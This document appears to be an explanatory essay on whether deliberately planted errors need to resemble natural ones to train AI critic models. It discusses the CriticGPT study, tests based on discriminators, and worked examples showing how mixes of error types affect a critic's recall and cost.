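# Whether planted errors must be realistic to train good critic models

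## Critic models and the two kinds of error they learn from

A critic model is a language model trained to point out errors in an answer, usually in words, to help a person or a training process judge that answer. Developers want critics because language models now produce more code, mathematics and analysis than people can check closely. Critics learn from two kinds of error. A natural error is a mistake that a model or a person made while trying to do the task well. A planted error is a mistake that someone deliberately put into existing work, so there is a record of where it is and what is wrong. Researchers disagree about how closely planted errors must resemble natural ones for training on them to work.

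A short Python function shows the difference. Its job is to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, reproduce a wrong answer that ChatGPT gave to this problem. With shorter variable names, it reads:

```
def common(a, b):
    shared = list(set(a).intersection(set(b)))
    shared.sort()
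    return list(set(shared))
```

The third line sorts the list. The fourth turns it back into a set, which doesn't preserve the sorted order. Given [6, 8, 1] as both arguments, the function returns [8, 1, 6]. It still passed the tests in HumanEval, the collection of 164 small programming problems that the task comes from, because the output happened to be in sorted order for the inputs in those tests.

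Someone who wanted to plant an error could start from a correct solution and change one word:

```
def common(a, b):
    shared = list(set(a).union(set(b)))
    shared.sort()
    return shared
```

This version returns everything that appears in either list. Testing it with one empty list exposes the error immediately, though ChatGPT's version passed that test. A reader can also catch the error by comparing the word "union" with the task description, whereas catching ChatGPT's error requires knowing how sets affect the order of items. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, suggests a similar contrast. It describes planted bugs as changes to a single visible token, and natural bugs as part of code that a model generated to look right.

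But a planted error can resemble a natural one in some ways and not others. Deleting the sorting line from a correct solution would produce much the same wrong output as ChatGPT's error, but the code would look different. Does the planted function have to resemble ChatGPT's for a critic trained on it to catch ChatGPT's mistake, and if so, in which respect?

### What a critic does and how it learns

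A critic takes in a question and an answer and writes a critique. Training a model to do this goes back to OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which taught language models to criticise summaries. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives a later example, in which the task was to open a file only if it was inside a directory called /safedir. The answer checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". The critique quoted that line and warned that a directory with a similar name would also pass the check.

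A person who reads such a comment can check one claim instead of searching a whole program. Critics rest on the assumption that verifying a bug is easier than finding it. In the summary experiments of Saunders and colleagues, people with model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. Critics have since gone into daily use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI code reviewer that by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 external code changes a day.

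AI help can also draw people towards the AI's own mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave raters candidate answers or partly completed subtasks rather than critiques. One of these two forms of help slightly raised overall accuracy, but on questions that the model got wrong, groups with help were right only 21 or 22% of the time, compared with about 36% for groups without it. This comparison was observational, but it is a reason to worry about critics that report nonexistent errors.

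Training by imitation is the simpler way to make a critic. The developer collects triples of a question *q*, a solution *y* and a good critique *c*, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to make those critiques more probable. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) gives the objective in its plainest form, a loss to minimise over the whole dataset *D*:

L = −Σ log P(*c* | *q*, *y*; θ)

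The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to each reference critique, given the question and solution. Every example therefore needs a correct critique. Saunders and colleagues collected theirs from people, while other teams use critiques written by a stronger model.

In reinforcement learning the critic writes its own critiques, and a reward makes the better ones more likely. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, built a small critic for answers that cite the wrong cell of a table or leave out rows. They first trained it to imitate a stronger model's judgements, because reinforcement learning alone produced malformed output. Then they rewarded it when its yes-or-no verdict matched a label, without constraining its reasoning. That stage requires trustworthy labels but no written critiques. The choice of reward also matters. *Critique-RL* (2025)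 includes a case in which a critic, after the first of two training stages, spotted the error but gave such poor advice that the revised answer was still wrong.

### Why natural errors are hard to train on

Natural errors have to be found before a critic can learn from them. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a collection of reasoning problems, three people checked each science solution and marked the first wrong step. All of them had a degree in the subject and had passed a competency test, but the team still discarded about 15% of the material. Searching old bug reports can also yield few usable examples. In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) searched four public collections of Java bugs for one family of crashes that could be repaired within a single method (one named block of code). From 3,202 bugs, they obtained 170 usable pairs of faulty and repaired code, 87 of which involved the same type of crash.

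People also disagree about the errors they find. When annotators listed the critical failures in how-to instructions for *How2Everything* (2026), their initial agreement was 0.273 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. After rounds of refinement, it was only 0.307 when they also had to agree on where the first failure was.

Many answers contain no error of the kind a developer is looking for. Yang and colleagues found table-reading errors in 46% of one model's responses to a standard set of questions, but in only 5.7% of another's. At the lower rate, someone has to read about 17 responses to find one with such an error, and that number grows as models improve.

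Then there are the errors that nobody noticed, which never enter the collection. Checking final answers misses many of them. In *ProcessBench* (2024), annotators found faulty steps in mathematical solutions whose final answers were correct; the share ran from 3.5% on one problem set to 51.8% on another, and it was higher on harder problems. Human review misses errors too. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, ran their code critic, CriticGPT, over ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, people looked again with the critique in hand, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. A second rater without critiques marked flawless answers down that far only 6% of the time. (The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so the two figures do not share a base.)

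### What planting provides

A person who plants an error knows where it is and can describe what is wrong with it. A critic can be trained to imitate the description, and the location can serve as a label for reinforcement learning. Knowing the error also makes critiques easier to grade. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors planted in scientific papers, annotators judged whether a model had identified the known error and disagreed in 32 of 285 cases (11%). This rate cannot be compared directly with Krippendorff's alpha, but McAleese and colleagues also found that raters agreed more about critiques when they had a description of the bug.

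The other gain from planting errors is a larger supply of examples. For *OctoPack* (2023), one researcher planted a bug by hand in a solution to each of the 164 HumanEval problems: 44 wrong values, 33 pieces of missing logic, 31 of excess logic, 25 wrong operators, 23 wrong variables and 8 wrong functions. Software can also plant bugs by following rules. In mutation testing, an old method for checking how good a program's tests are, a tool makes many copies of the program and puts one small bug in each, for instance by replacing "<" with "≤". Language models can write whole examples, and Eslamloo and Roy used one to generate 4,275 new pairs from their 170 real ones.

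The record that comes with a planted error can still be wrong. In a sample of 500 of those generated pairs, running the code confirmed 84.2%, though the unconfirmed pairs may still be valid. The original work may also have faults. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's official solutions, affecting 11% of the problems. A critic that reported such a defect would look wrong to a grader who knew only about the planted bug.

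### Terms for errors and critics

The first three examples below use the same case, in which 20 of 100 answers contain one error each and a critic reports 25 errors, 15 of them real.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real errors that the critic catches | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Precision | Share of reported errors that are real | 15 of 25, or 60% |
| Base rate | Share of examined work that contains an error | 20 of 100, or 20% |
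| Coverage | Share of natural error kinds that appear at all among the planted ones, whatever their frequency | A model makes five kinds of error and the planted set includes four: 80% |
| Difficulty | How often a stated critic or repairer fails on an error | Critic A misses a bug in 8 of 10 attempts, critic B in 1 of 10: hard for A, easy for B |
| Adversarial selection | Keeping or rewarding planted errors because a current critic misses them | Someone plants three bugs and keeps the one that the critic overlooked |

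Precision depends heavily on the base rate of errors. Suppose the critic in the table always catches 75% of errors and raises a false alarm on one correct answer in eight. Its precision is 86% if half of all answers contain an error, as in the test Yang and colleagues gave their critic, but 24% if one answer in twenty does.

How much recall to give up for precision depends on the use. For a reviewer that addresses people, Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximise

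P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

because programmers stop using a noisy tool. For automatic checks during the training of a code-writing model they accept more false alarms in order to catch more mistakes.

### Match natural errors, or aim for coverage and difficulty

One position is that planted errors should match natural errors, the ones models make by themselves, in kind, context and proportion. The reason is that training rewards a critic for using any feature that separates faulty work from sound work, even an irrelevant one. A planted error may carry an irrelevant sign that gives it away, such as an oddly phrased comment beside the changed line. A critic that relies on this sign will fail on natural errors, which lack it.

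Shortcuts of this sort do occur. Eslamloo and Roy trained classifiers to pick the faulty version in each pair, and on real bugs they were right 70 to 75% of the time. A rule that only compared the lengths of the two versions scored 84.7%, because repairs tend to add code. On the 36 pairs where the repair added no code, the classifiers' accuracy fell to about chance.

Yang and colleagues tested this directly on a critic, training the same small model once on natural table-reading errors and once on errors planted by rules. Natural errors raised its overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 69.5% to 78.2%. Planted errors helped on familiar models and tables but made the critic worse than an untrained one on less familiar material such as financial tables. The researchers suspect that it had picked up biases in the planted data. But their rules produced only four types of error,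 so either poor coverage or poor realism could explain the result. For models that repair code, *BugPilot* (2025) reports that training on accidental bugs gave 2% better performance than training on deliberate ones, with half as many examples.

The rival position is that planted errors should be varied and hard for the current critic to catch, even if a classifier can tell them from natural ones. Its supporters can point out that developers can't match the full natural distribution, only the errors that someone has noticed, and that a critic is most useful on errors no one has noticed. Matching natural proportions would also fill the training set with common errors that the critic already catches and leave few examples of rare, serious ones.

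*DataTrace* (2026), a test of models that trace faults in data pipelines, shows how narrow a natural sample can be. Its ten real incidents were almost all silent logic errors, while its planted faults included structural ones and some with obvious symptoms. By the benchmark's own measure, the mixes of fault families in the two sets differed as much as possible. The three models tested still ranked in the same order on both sets. This is mildly encouraging, but it concerns testing rather than training.

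Deliberately planted errors can look realistic. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning code to make tasks harder, grades the bugs for realism from 1 to 5. The lowest grade is for open sabotage with a made-up justification in the comments, and the highest is for bugs that could pass for honest mistakes.

The underlying disagreement is about what carries over from training. If a critic gets better at tracing values through a program and comparing the result with the task, a hard but unnatural bug is good practice for natural ones. If it gets better at recognising patterns, only the patterns in the training set help, and the "union" example will not help it catch ChatGPT's sorting mistake. Probably both happen, in proportions that vary with the model and the training method. A discriminator, here a classifier trained to tell planted errors from natural ones, cannot settle this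 alone, because it may rely on a difference that does not harm the critic's training.

### Four kinds of system

Experiments on critics themselves are few, so much of the evidence comes from their relatives.

| System | Takes in | Puts out | Succeeds when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | A question and an answer | Comments on errors | A judge can confirm a real error, with few false alarms |
| Bug detector | Code | A verdict or a location | The verdict or location is right |
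| Repairer | Faulty code, often with a bug report or failing test | Changed code | The changed code works |
| Self-corrector | Its own unfinished answer | The rest of the answer, with corrections | The final answer is right |

Bug detectors, like critics, must decide whether anything is wrong. A detector can reach the right verdict through a shortcut like code length, but such a shortcut is little help to a critic that has to explain its verdict. The distinction is less clear for critics like the one Yang and colleagues built, which was rewarded for a yes-or-no verdict.

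Fixing a bug requires understanding it, so results on which bugs are useful for training repair models may well carry over to critics. But repair models are usually given code known to contain a bug, so their scores are weak evidence about false alarms on correct work.

Self-correctors resemble critic models least. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), a model trained on reasoning with planted mistakes had to recognise an error in the middle of its own work and then correct it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own output. Averaged over 14 models, accuracy was 64.5% lower in relative terms when the error was in the model's own output. A self-corrector can therefore fail on a mistake that the same model would have criticised in someone else's answer, however realistic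 its training errors were. Even so, when Tsui showed models natural errors from their own earlier work as if a user had made them, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8%.

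## A code critic trained on hard bugs that people planted

OpenAI's code critic, CriticGPT, was trained largely on bugs that people had planted in ChatGPT's code. McAleese and colleagues asked for bugs subtle enough that an existing critic would sometimes miss them. They report that the planted bugs differed considerably from the mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself, yet the critic also did well on natural bugs. This result supports the view that difficulty matters more than realism, but less strongly than it first appears to, because the planted bugs had several other advantages as training material.

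### From testing critics to training them

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained their earlier summary critics on natural errors and used planted flaws only for testing. People reported more flaws when they saw eight model-written critiques beside a summary, but some of the extra flaws might have been plausible but not real. To check, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Readers given critiques found the recorded flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without them.

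Jan Leike, who ran the OpenAI team that later built CriticGPT, saw this as a general way to measure whether AI help works. The test is to make a real answer worse and see whether a person can find what changed. When Leike presented the idea to researchers in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), one objected that a judge might detect the editing rather than the flaw. Leike agreed that the flaws should come from something like a natural distribution, and that removing the accidental clues could be difficult. In a podcast interview that July, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he suggested having AI systems plant the flaws, which would give "a more honest distribution" of what such systems get wrong. Despite these concerns about realism, the team later used human-planted bugs to train CriticGPT as well as to test it.

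### How contractors planted the bugs

The code came from the questions and ChatGPT answers that OpenAI collects for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. The team kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python and took the largest block of code from each. A contractor then added one or more subtle bugs to the code and explained each bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. McAleese and colleagues call this tampering.

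The team also gave contractors a critic and told them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This filter is lenient, since a bug that the critic catches 80% of the time still has about a 49% chance of passing (1 − 0.8³). The team didn't strictly enforce the rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for critics and for the researchers themselves. They replaced the contractors' critic twice during the project, so some of the bugs were hard for ChatGPT and others for an early CriticGPT.

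Besides the shortage of serious errors, McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for not simply using unmodified answers. Raters may be unable to tell whether an obscure claim in a critique is true, they may miss an important problem that the critique left out, and style can sway them. The researchers wanted a method that would eventually work on long, open-ended tasks, where there is no test for whether an answer is right.

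The researchers also preferred tampering with ChatGPT's programs to using an existing collection of bugs, because this kept the surrounding code close to what language models write. People added only the mistakes, so any lack of realism lay in which mistakes they chose to make and how often.

### From rankings to a critic

The contractor who had planted a bug then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one taken from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it found the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful or comprehensive.

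The team trained a reward model to predict these overall rankings, then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT was therefore not directly rewarded for finding a planted bug. The bug affected training through the contractor, who knew about it and could immediately see which critiques had caught it.

The full version of CriticGPT also searches for a good critique each time it reads an answer. The search repeatedly makes the model quote a passage and comment on it, produces 28 candidate critiques, and picks the one with the highest value of

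reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also raise more false alarms. The default setting gives about four comments per answer. Some of the study's results are for a simpler version without the search, labelled "RL only".

### Results on planted and natural bugs

The team tested critics on two sets of code. Human Inserted Bugs contained tampered answers held back from training. Human Detected Bugs contained unaltered ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored low and found a clear problem in. The detected bugs were natural, but the set leaves out any that raters missed. They were also less severe on average than the inserted bugs, and people reviewing the code were more likely to cover them fully.

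CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on an answer. The researchers attributed the reviewers' poor results mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in specialist knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They also estimated that a model without the critic training would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match the RL-only CriticGPT. Leike (2024) warned in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* against reading too much into such gains, since the test bugs came from the same process as the training bugs.

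The detected bugs are a better test of transfer. On these bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons and to human critiques in 62.8%. They preferred critiques by people working with CriticGPT to those by people working alone in 60.4%. The study's 69% confidence intervals extend about two to three percentage points either side, and doubling them to get roughly the usual 95% intervals still leaves all three results above 50%.

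The preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT doesn't measure what share of bugs each one caught, though. According to OpenAI, CriticGPT beat ChatGPT partly because it made fewer trivial complaints and invented fewer problems. Leike said the comparison was somewhat unfair to ChatGPT, because contractors had instructions about what a critique should look like and ChatGPT didn't exactly follow them.

Production ChatGPT also had far more training than CriticGPT, which makes it hard to see what the new data contributed. So the team trained another model, "ChatGPT (less training)", on part of ChatGPT's usual data, with a duration and settings similar to CriticGPT's. They even chose the saved version that did best on inserted bugs. On the detected bugs, the RL-only CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this model.

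This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the training data. Training on critiques of mostly tampered code produced a better critic of natural code than the same amount of training on ordinary ChatGPT data. But the result can't show that planted bugs are better than natural ones, because the comparison didn't include an equally good collection of natural bugs with critiques.

Another sign of transfer is that CriticGPT's critiques led people to substantial problems in ChatGPT answers that were supposedly flawless. Most of those tasks didn't involve code. A rater had also missed these errors, unlike the ones in Human Detected Bugs. We don't know how many other errors the critic missed.

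### What removing the planted bugs showed

The team also trained critics using only comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both inserted bugs and detected natural ones. This suggests that realism was not what mattered most. If it were, removing the artificial bugs from training should have improved results on natural bugs, or at least done little harm.

The evidence is thin. McAleese and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of human raters for this experiment and published no figures. They reported only that the critics "severely under-performed" at the compute budget available. The two kinds of training material also differed in many ways. The first row of the table below shows the token totals that McAleese and colleagues report, divided by the average length of an answer.

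| | Tampered answers | Unmodified answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate number | 7,300 | 5,700 |
| Contains a serious error | Almost always | Often not |
| Rater knows of a specific bug | Yes | No |
| Includes a human-written critique to rank | Yes | No |
| Someone checked that a critic could miss the bug | Usually | No |
| Source of the error, if there is one | A person | ChatGPT |

Removing the tampered answers would have removed more than half the data, unless the team added other data to replace them, which they don't report doing. (They describe tampered answers as the large majority of their training data, but the share is about 56% by these counts.) Removing these answers also removed every human-written critique, most of the serious errors and all the bugs that someone had tried to make difficult. Any of these changes could have made the critics worse.

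The researchers suspect the cause was that raters had no known bug to refer to. Without one, raters agreed less often about which critique was better, and the reward model learned from noisier rankings. For example, if two raters each independently pick the better critique 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of pairs. If each is right only 60% of the time, they agree on 52%, barely more than the 50% expected by chance, and their rankings give a reward model little to learn from.

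The agreement data fit this explanation. Raters often disagreed about critiques of low-scoring code, much of which presumably contained errors, so a shortage of errors is unlikely to explain all the disagreement. Agreement was much better on inserted bugs, where raters had a description of the bug, and better still when they judged only whether a critique mentioned that bug. But the inserted bugs also differed in kind from the other bugs, so they might just be easier to agree about.

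Later work shows that natural errors can train a good critic when there is another way to judge its critiques. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on programs that a model had written while trying to solve competition problems, with no planted bugs. The critic commented on a program, the model revised it, and the critic earned a reward if the new version passed all the tests.

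On CodeContests, a collection of hard problems, the model solved 7.88% at its first attempt and 8.36% after revising with its own critiques, without critic training. With the trained critic, it solved 11.76% after one round of criticism and revision and 15.15% after three. The untrained model could also reach 11.76% in one round, but only if it saw the test results before writing its critique, which the trained critic did not need.

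This is roughly what we would expect if CriticGPT's training had worked mostly because the answer was known. It doesn't directly confirm that, because Xie and colleagues didn't compare natural bugs with planted ones, and their critic learned to help a model revise code rather than to help a person judge it. Their method also needs tests. For the open-ended tasks McAleese and colleagues had in mind, planting an error may be one of the few ways to know it is there.

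A cleaner experiment would train critics on equal numbers of natural and planted bugs, matched for difficulty and each with a good description. OpenAI had some of the material for this, since the answers in Human Detected Bugs came with descriptions of the bugs from the people who had caught them, but the team used that set for testing.

### What the critic lost

The RL-only version of CriticGPT improved on ChatGPT more for inserted bugs than for detected ones. McAleese and colleagues write that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. They don't list the types or say how much recall the critic lost on each.

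The ranking procedure may explain this. If contractors seldom planted some type of error, a comment about that type seldom matched the bug they had in mind, so it was unlikely to raise a critique's rank. It could easily lower the rank by looking like a nitpick or a false alarm. Training on such rankings would reward a critic for leaving out that type of error, even if it could still recognise it.

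On detected bugs, the RL-only critic was sometimes less comprehensive than production ChatGPT, which the researchers attribute to its greater caution and smaller training budget. The search step restored some comprehensiveness on both inserted and detected bugs, but it also increased false alarms. However, the search can only choose among comments that the critic still writes, and it chooses them using a reward model trained on the same rankings.

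This is the study's best evidence for distribution matching, and it concerns the proportions of error types. The harm came from how rarely contractors planted certain types. Nothing suggests that the bugs they did plant needed to look more like ChatGPT's. A developer could respond by planting more of the neglected types, without making any single bug more natural.

The other disappointment came on competition problems. The team had ChatGPT attempt hard problems many times to collect pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. The errors were natural, and people struggled to tell the two solutions apart. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running any code, and some of them saw a critique of each solution. The critiques helped slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Leike called this experiment the real test and described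 the result as "a resounding 'maybe'".

The result doesn't show that unrealistic training bugs caused the problem, because the critic was an early version without the search step and the team didn't test one trained on natural failures. They suspected a mismatch in effort, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce each pair while the critic wrote only one critique of each solution. Still, this was the only one of the three tests whose bugs were both natural and hard, the kind people most need help with. The inserted bugs weren't natural, and the detected bugs were easier to find. CriticGPT therefore has no clear success on bugs that were both natural and hard.

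McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted and natural bugs among the key limitations of their work. They propose training models to plant subtle bugs instead of paying people to do it, and think it quite plausible that these bugs would be closer to an assistant's usual mistakes. But a trained generator can drift away from those mistakes too. The study was also limited to short programs with no other files to consult, and it didn't look at bugs spread across many lines. CriticGPT still reported nonexistent problems at a high rate. The researchers didn't use its critiques to train a better code-writing model, which would have been expensive.

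Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, and colleagues later wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for practical deployment. Their own reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code. They don't say whether they used planted bugs to train it.

### Telling tampered code from untampered code

In the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers, called discriminators, to tell tampered code from untampered code. They didn't train any to tell planted bugs from ChatGPT's natural bugs, so the discriminators' scores don't measure how realistic the planted bugs were.

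Each discriminator was a language model that read a program and estimated the probability that it was good. The team trained the discriminators on pairs of good and bad code, along with a large amount of code from other sources. One aim was to make sure that contractors hadn't left some trivial sign of their work. In a test with equal numbers of tampered and untampered programs, small models struggled, and performance improved smoothly with model size.

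The small models struggled, which is good evidence against crude telltale signs, because even a small model could probably learn those. The larger models may have succeeded by finding the bugs or by noticing subtler traces of human editing in machine-written code. McAleese and colleagues don't report a control with harmless human edits. It would have helped to separate these explanations, because a model that looks for bugs should not flag such edits. It would also have answered the objection that Leike heard in 2023. The labels were imperfect too, because an untampered program could contain ChatGPT's own mistakes.

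The team also wanted to use the discriminators to check whether critics were reporting all the flaws the model could recognise. In the AXRP interview, Leike had argued that if a model has any knowledge that a piece of code is flawed, training it as a discriminator should bring that knowledge out, because the training can adjust every weight in the model. A critic that found fewer flaws than the discriminator would then be leaving some out.

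The results didn't support this. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. This figure covers only those cases and is not CriticGPT's overall detection rate. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator doesn't bring out all the information a model has about a bug. In general, the discriminators' scores were poor predictors of how well the critics would do, so running a critic on a planted bug is a better way to measure how hard the bug is for it.

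## What it shows when a classifier can tell planted errors from natural ones

McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to tell tampered code from untampered code, whereas arguments about realism usually depend on whether planted errors can be told from natural ones. These two comparisons are easy to confuse, and a high score means something different in each.

A planted-versus-natural discriminator predicts whether the error in a piece of work was put there on purpose. High accuracy shows that the two sets differ, but the difference may be in style, length or proportions and do a critic no harm. For example, the Java methods that Eslamloo and Roy generated are denser than real ones, with a median of 1.43 lines per statement against 1.75. A discriminator could use this difference, but training on denser code probably does a critic little harm. The generated methods also leave out much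 of the unrelated code that surrounds a real bug. This difference could matter more, because a critic trained on them gets less practice at searching for bugs.

A planted-versus-correct discriminator predicts whether a piece of work contains a planted error. Critics have to do the same, so high accuracy is fine if it comes from finding the errors. The danger is that it comes from a telltale sign, a feature that gives away a planted error without being part of what makes the work wrong. A critic could learn to look for the made-up comments that accompany the least realistic bugs in *BuggyMLE* instead of the bugs themselves. One of the more realistic bugs outputs the indices that would sort a list of predictions, when the task needs each prediction's rank. That code compiles and has no suspicious comment.

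### What a discriminator's accuracy measures

Suppose natural errors follow a probability distribution P and planted errors follow Q. The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of examples. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Any discriminator amounts to a set A of examples that it labels "planted". It is right on a share Q(A) of the planted errors and a share 1 − P(A) of the natural ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two shares, is

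½ [Q(A) + 1 − P(A)] = ½ + ½ [Q(A) − P(A)]

The best choice of A makes the last bracket equal to TV, so the best possible accuracy is ½ + TV/2. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) states the same fact as an error rate of ½ − TV/2. An accuracy of 70% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.4. The true distance may be larger, because a real discriminator may be less accurate than the best possible one. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) bases its estimates on this one-sided relationship.

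A classifier two-sample test uses the same idea to check whether two sets differ at all. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a version in which the tester takes equal samples from both sets, labels them 0 and 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, the accuracy should be close to 50%. With 400 held-out examples, chance typically moves the result by about 2.5 percentage points, so 60% would be strong evidence of a difference. With 40,000 examples, even 51% would be strong evidence. A large enough test can therefore detect differences that are too small to matter.

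Some researchers ask people or language models to judge realism instead of training a classifier. For *SWE-Synth* (2025), a collection of generated bugs and fixes, 11 people with Python experience gave 377 verdicts on whether a bug was real. They were right 55% of the time, correctly identifying 65% of the real bugs and 45% of the synthetic ones. *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents must write tests that expose bugs, paired 700 planted bugs with 700 from the projects' own histories. Two language models had to pick the more realistic bug in each pair, scoring little better than chance, at 51.6% and 52.1%. When the researchers added conspicuous artefacts to 100 of the planted bugs, accuracy on those pairs rose to 92% and 84.5%.

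The artefact check is useful because it shows that the models would have detected crude signs of planting. But the researchers had matched each pair by project and size of edit, so neither could reveal which bug was planted. The models also had no labelled examples to show how often each type of bug occurred in either set, so they had little chance of detecting that the planted set contained too many bugs of one type or none of another.

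### When a mismatched mix trains a better critic

Proportions alone can produce a high discriminator score, as an invented example shows. Say 90% of natural errors are slips, such as using the wrong variable, and 10% are omitted conditions, such as a missing check for an empty list. Planted errors of each type look exactly like natural ones of that type. After training on *n* examples of a type, the critic's recall on it is

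slips: 1 − exp(−*n*/200)

omitted conditions: 1 − exp(−*n*/400)

These learning curves are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. The example also ignores false alarms and assumes that practice on one type of error doesn't help with the other.

The developer can plant 1,000 errors. If they match the natural proportions, they plant 900 slips and 100 omissions, and recall is 0.989 on slips and 0.221 on omissions. Recall on natural errors is then 0.9 × 0.989 + 0.1 × 0.221, or about 0.912. With 500 of each, recall is 0.918 on slips and 0.713 on omissions, and recall on natural errors falls slightly to 0.897. A discriminator can easily detect the even split. If it labels every slip natural and every omission planted, it is right on 90% of the natural errors and 50% of the planted ones, for a balanced accuracy of 70%.

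So the matched mix wins narrowly on recall. Now suppose that missing an omission costs 20 times as much as missing a slip. Counting a missed slip as 1, the expected cost per natural error is

matched: 0.9 × 0.011 + 0.1 × 0.779 × 20 ≈ 1.57

even: 0.9 × 0.082 + 0.1 × 0.287 × 20 ≈ 0.65

The easily detected mix is less than half as costly. The table adds three more mixes under the same assumptions.

| Slips / omissions planted | Best discriminator | Recall on slips | Recall on omissions | Recall on natural errors | Expected cost |
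|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 0 | 55% | 0.993 | 0 | 0.894 | 2.01 |
| 900 / 100 | 50% | 0.989 | 0.221 | 0.912 | 1.57 |
| 720 / 280 | 59% | 0.973 | 0.503 | 0.926 | 1.02 |
| 500 / 500 | 70% | 0.918 | 0.713 | 0.897 | 0.65 |
| 320 / 680 | 79% | 0.798 | 0.817 | 0.800 | 0.55 |

Even for plain recall, the 720/280 mix does better than matching, because after several hundred slips the critic learns very little from another one. The cheapest mix is also the easiest to tell from natural errors, and the most expensive is hard to distinguish from them. Leaving out omissions altogether raises the best discriminator's accuracy to only 55%. People in the *SWE-Synth* study scored about the same, so a result like theirs can't rule out that a whole type of error is missing.

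The advantage of a flatter mix doesn't depend on these particular curves. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, imagine a history exam that is 90% European and 10% Chinese. If a student's error rate on each topic falls in proportion to 1/*n* with *n* hours of study, the best plan is to spend 75% of the time on European history and 25% on Chinese. This reduces the error rate by 20% compared with a 90/10 split. If error falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√*n*, the best split is about 81/19 and the gain is only about 3%. In general, if error falls as 1/*n*^α on every topic, with α between 0 and 1, the best share of study time for a topic that makes up a share *p* of the exam is proportional to

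*p*^(1/(α + 1))

This always lies between the exam's proportions and an equal split. González and Abu-Mostafa (2015) had already argued in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones* that matching is not always best. The difficulty for someone building a critic is that the gain depends on learning curves they would have to estimate.

Copying natural proportions can also leave out rare errors by chance. If a type makes up one natural error in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 errors drawn in natural proportions has a 37% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

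### Correcting proportions with weights

A developer who wants natural proportions from a mismatched set can use importance weighting, which multiplies each planted error's contribution to the training loss by P(*x*)/Q(*x*), the ratio of its natural frequency to its planted frequency. For the even split above, slips get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and omissions get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

An accurate planted-versus-natural discriminator can supply the weights. If it has trained on equal numbers of both and assigns an error a well-calibrated probability *d* of being natural, the error's weight is *d*/(1 − *d*). In the example, it would give a slip a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64, which produces the same weight of 1.8. The developer can also adjust the weights for how serious it is to miss each kind of error. Counting a missed omission 20 times raises its weight from 0.2 to 4.

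But weighting can't make up for a type of error that is absent from the planted set, since Q(*x*) is then zero. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that weighted estimates vary a lot when two distributions overlap only slightly, and that weighting doesn't apply without modification when some of the target has no overlap.

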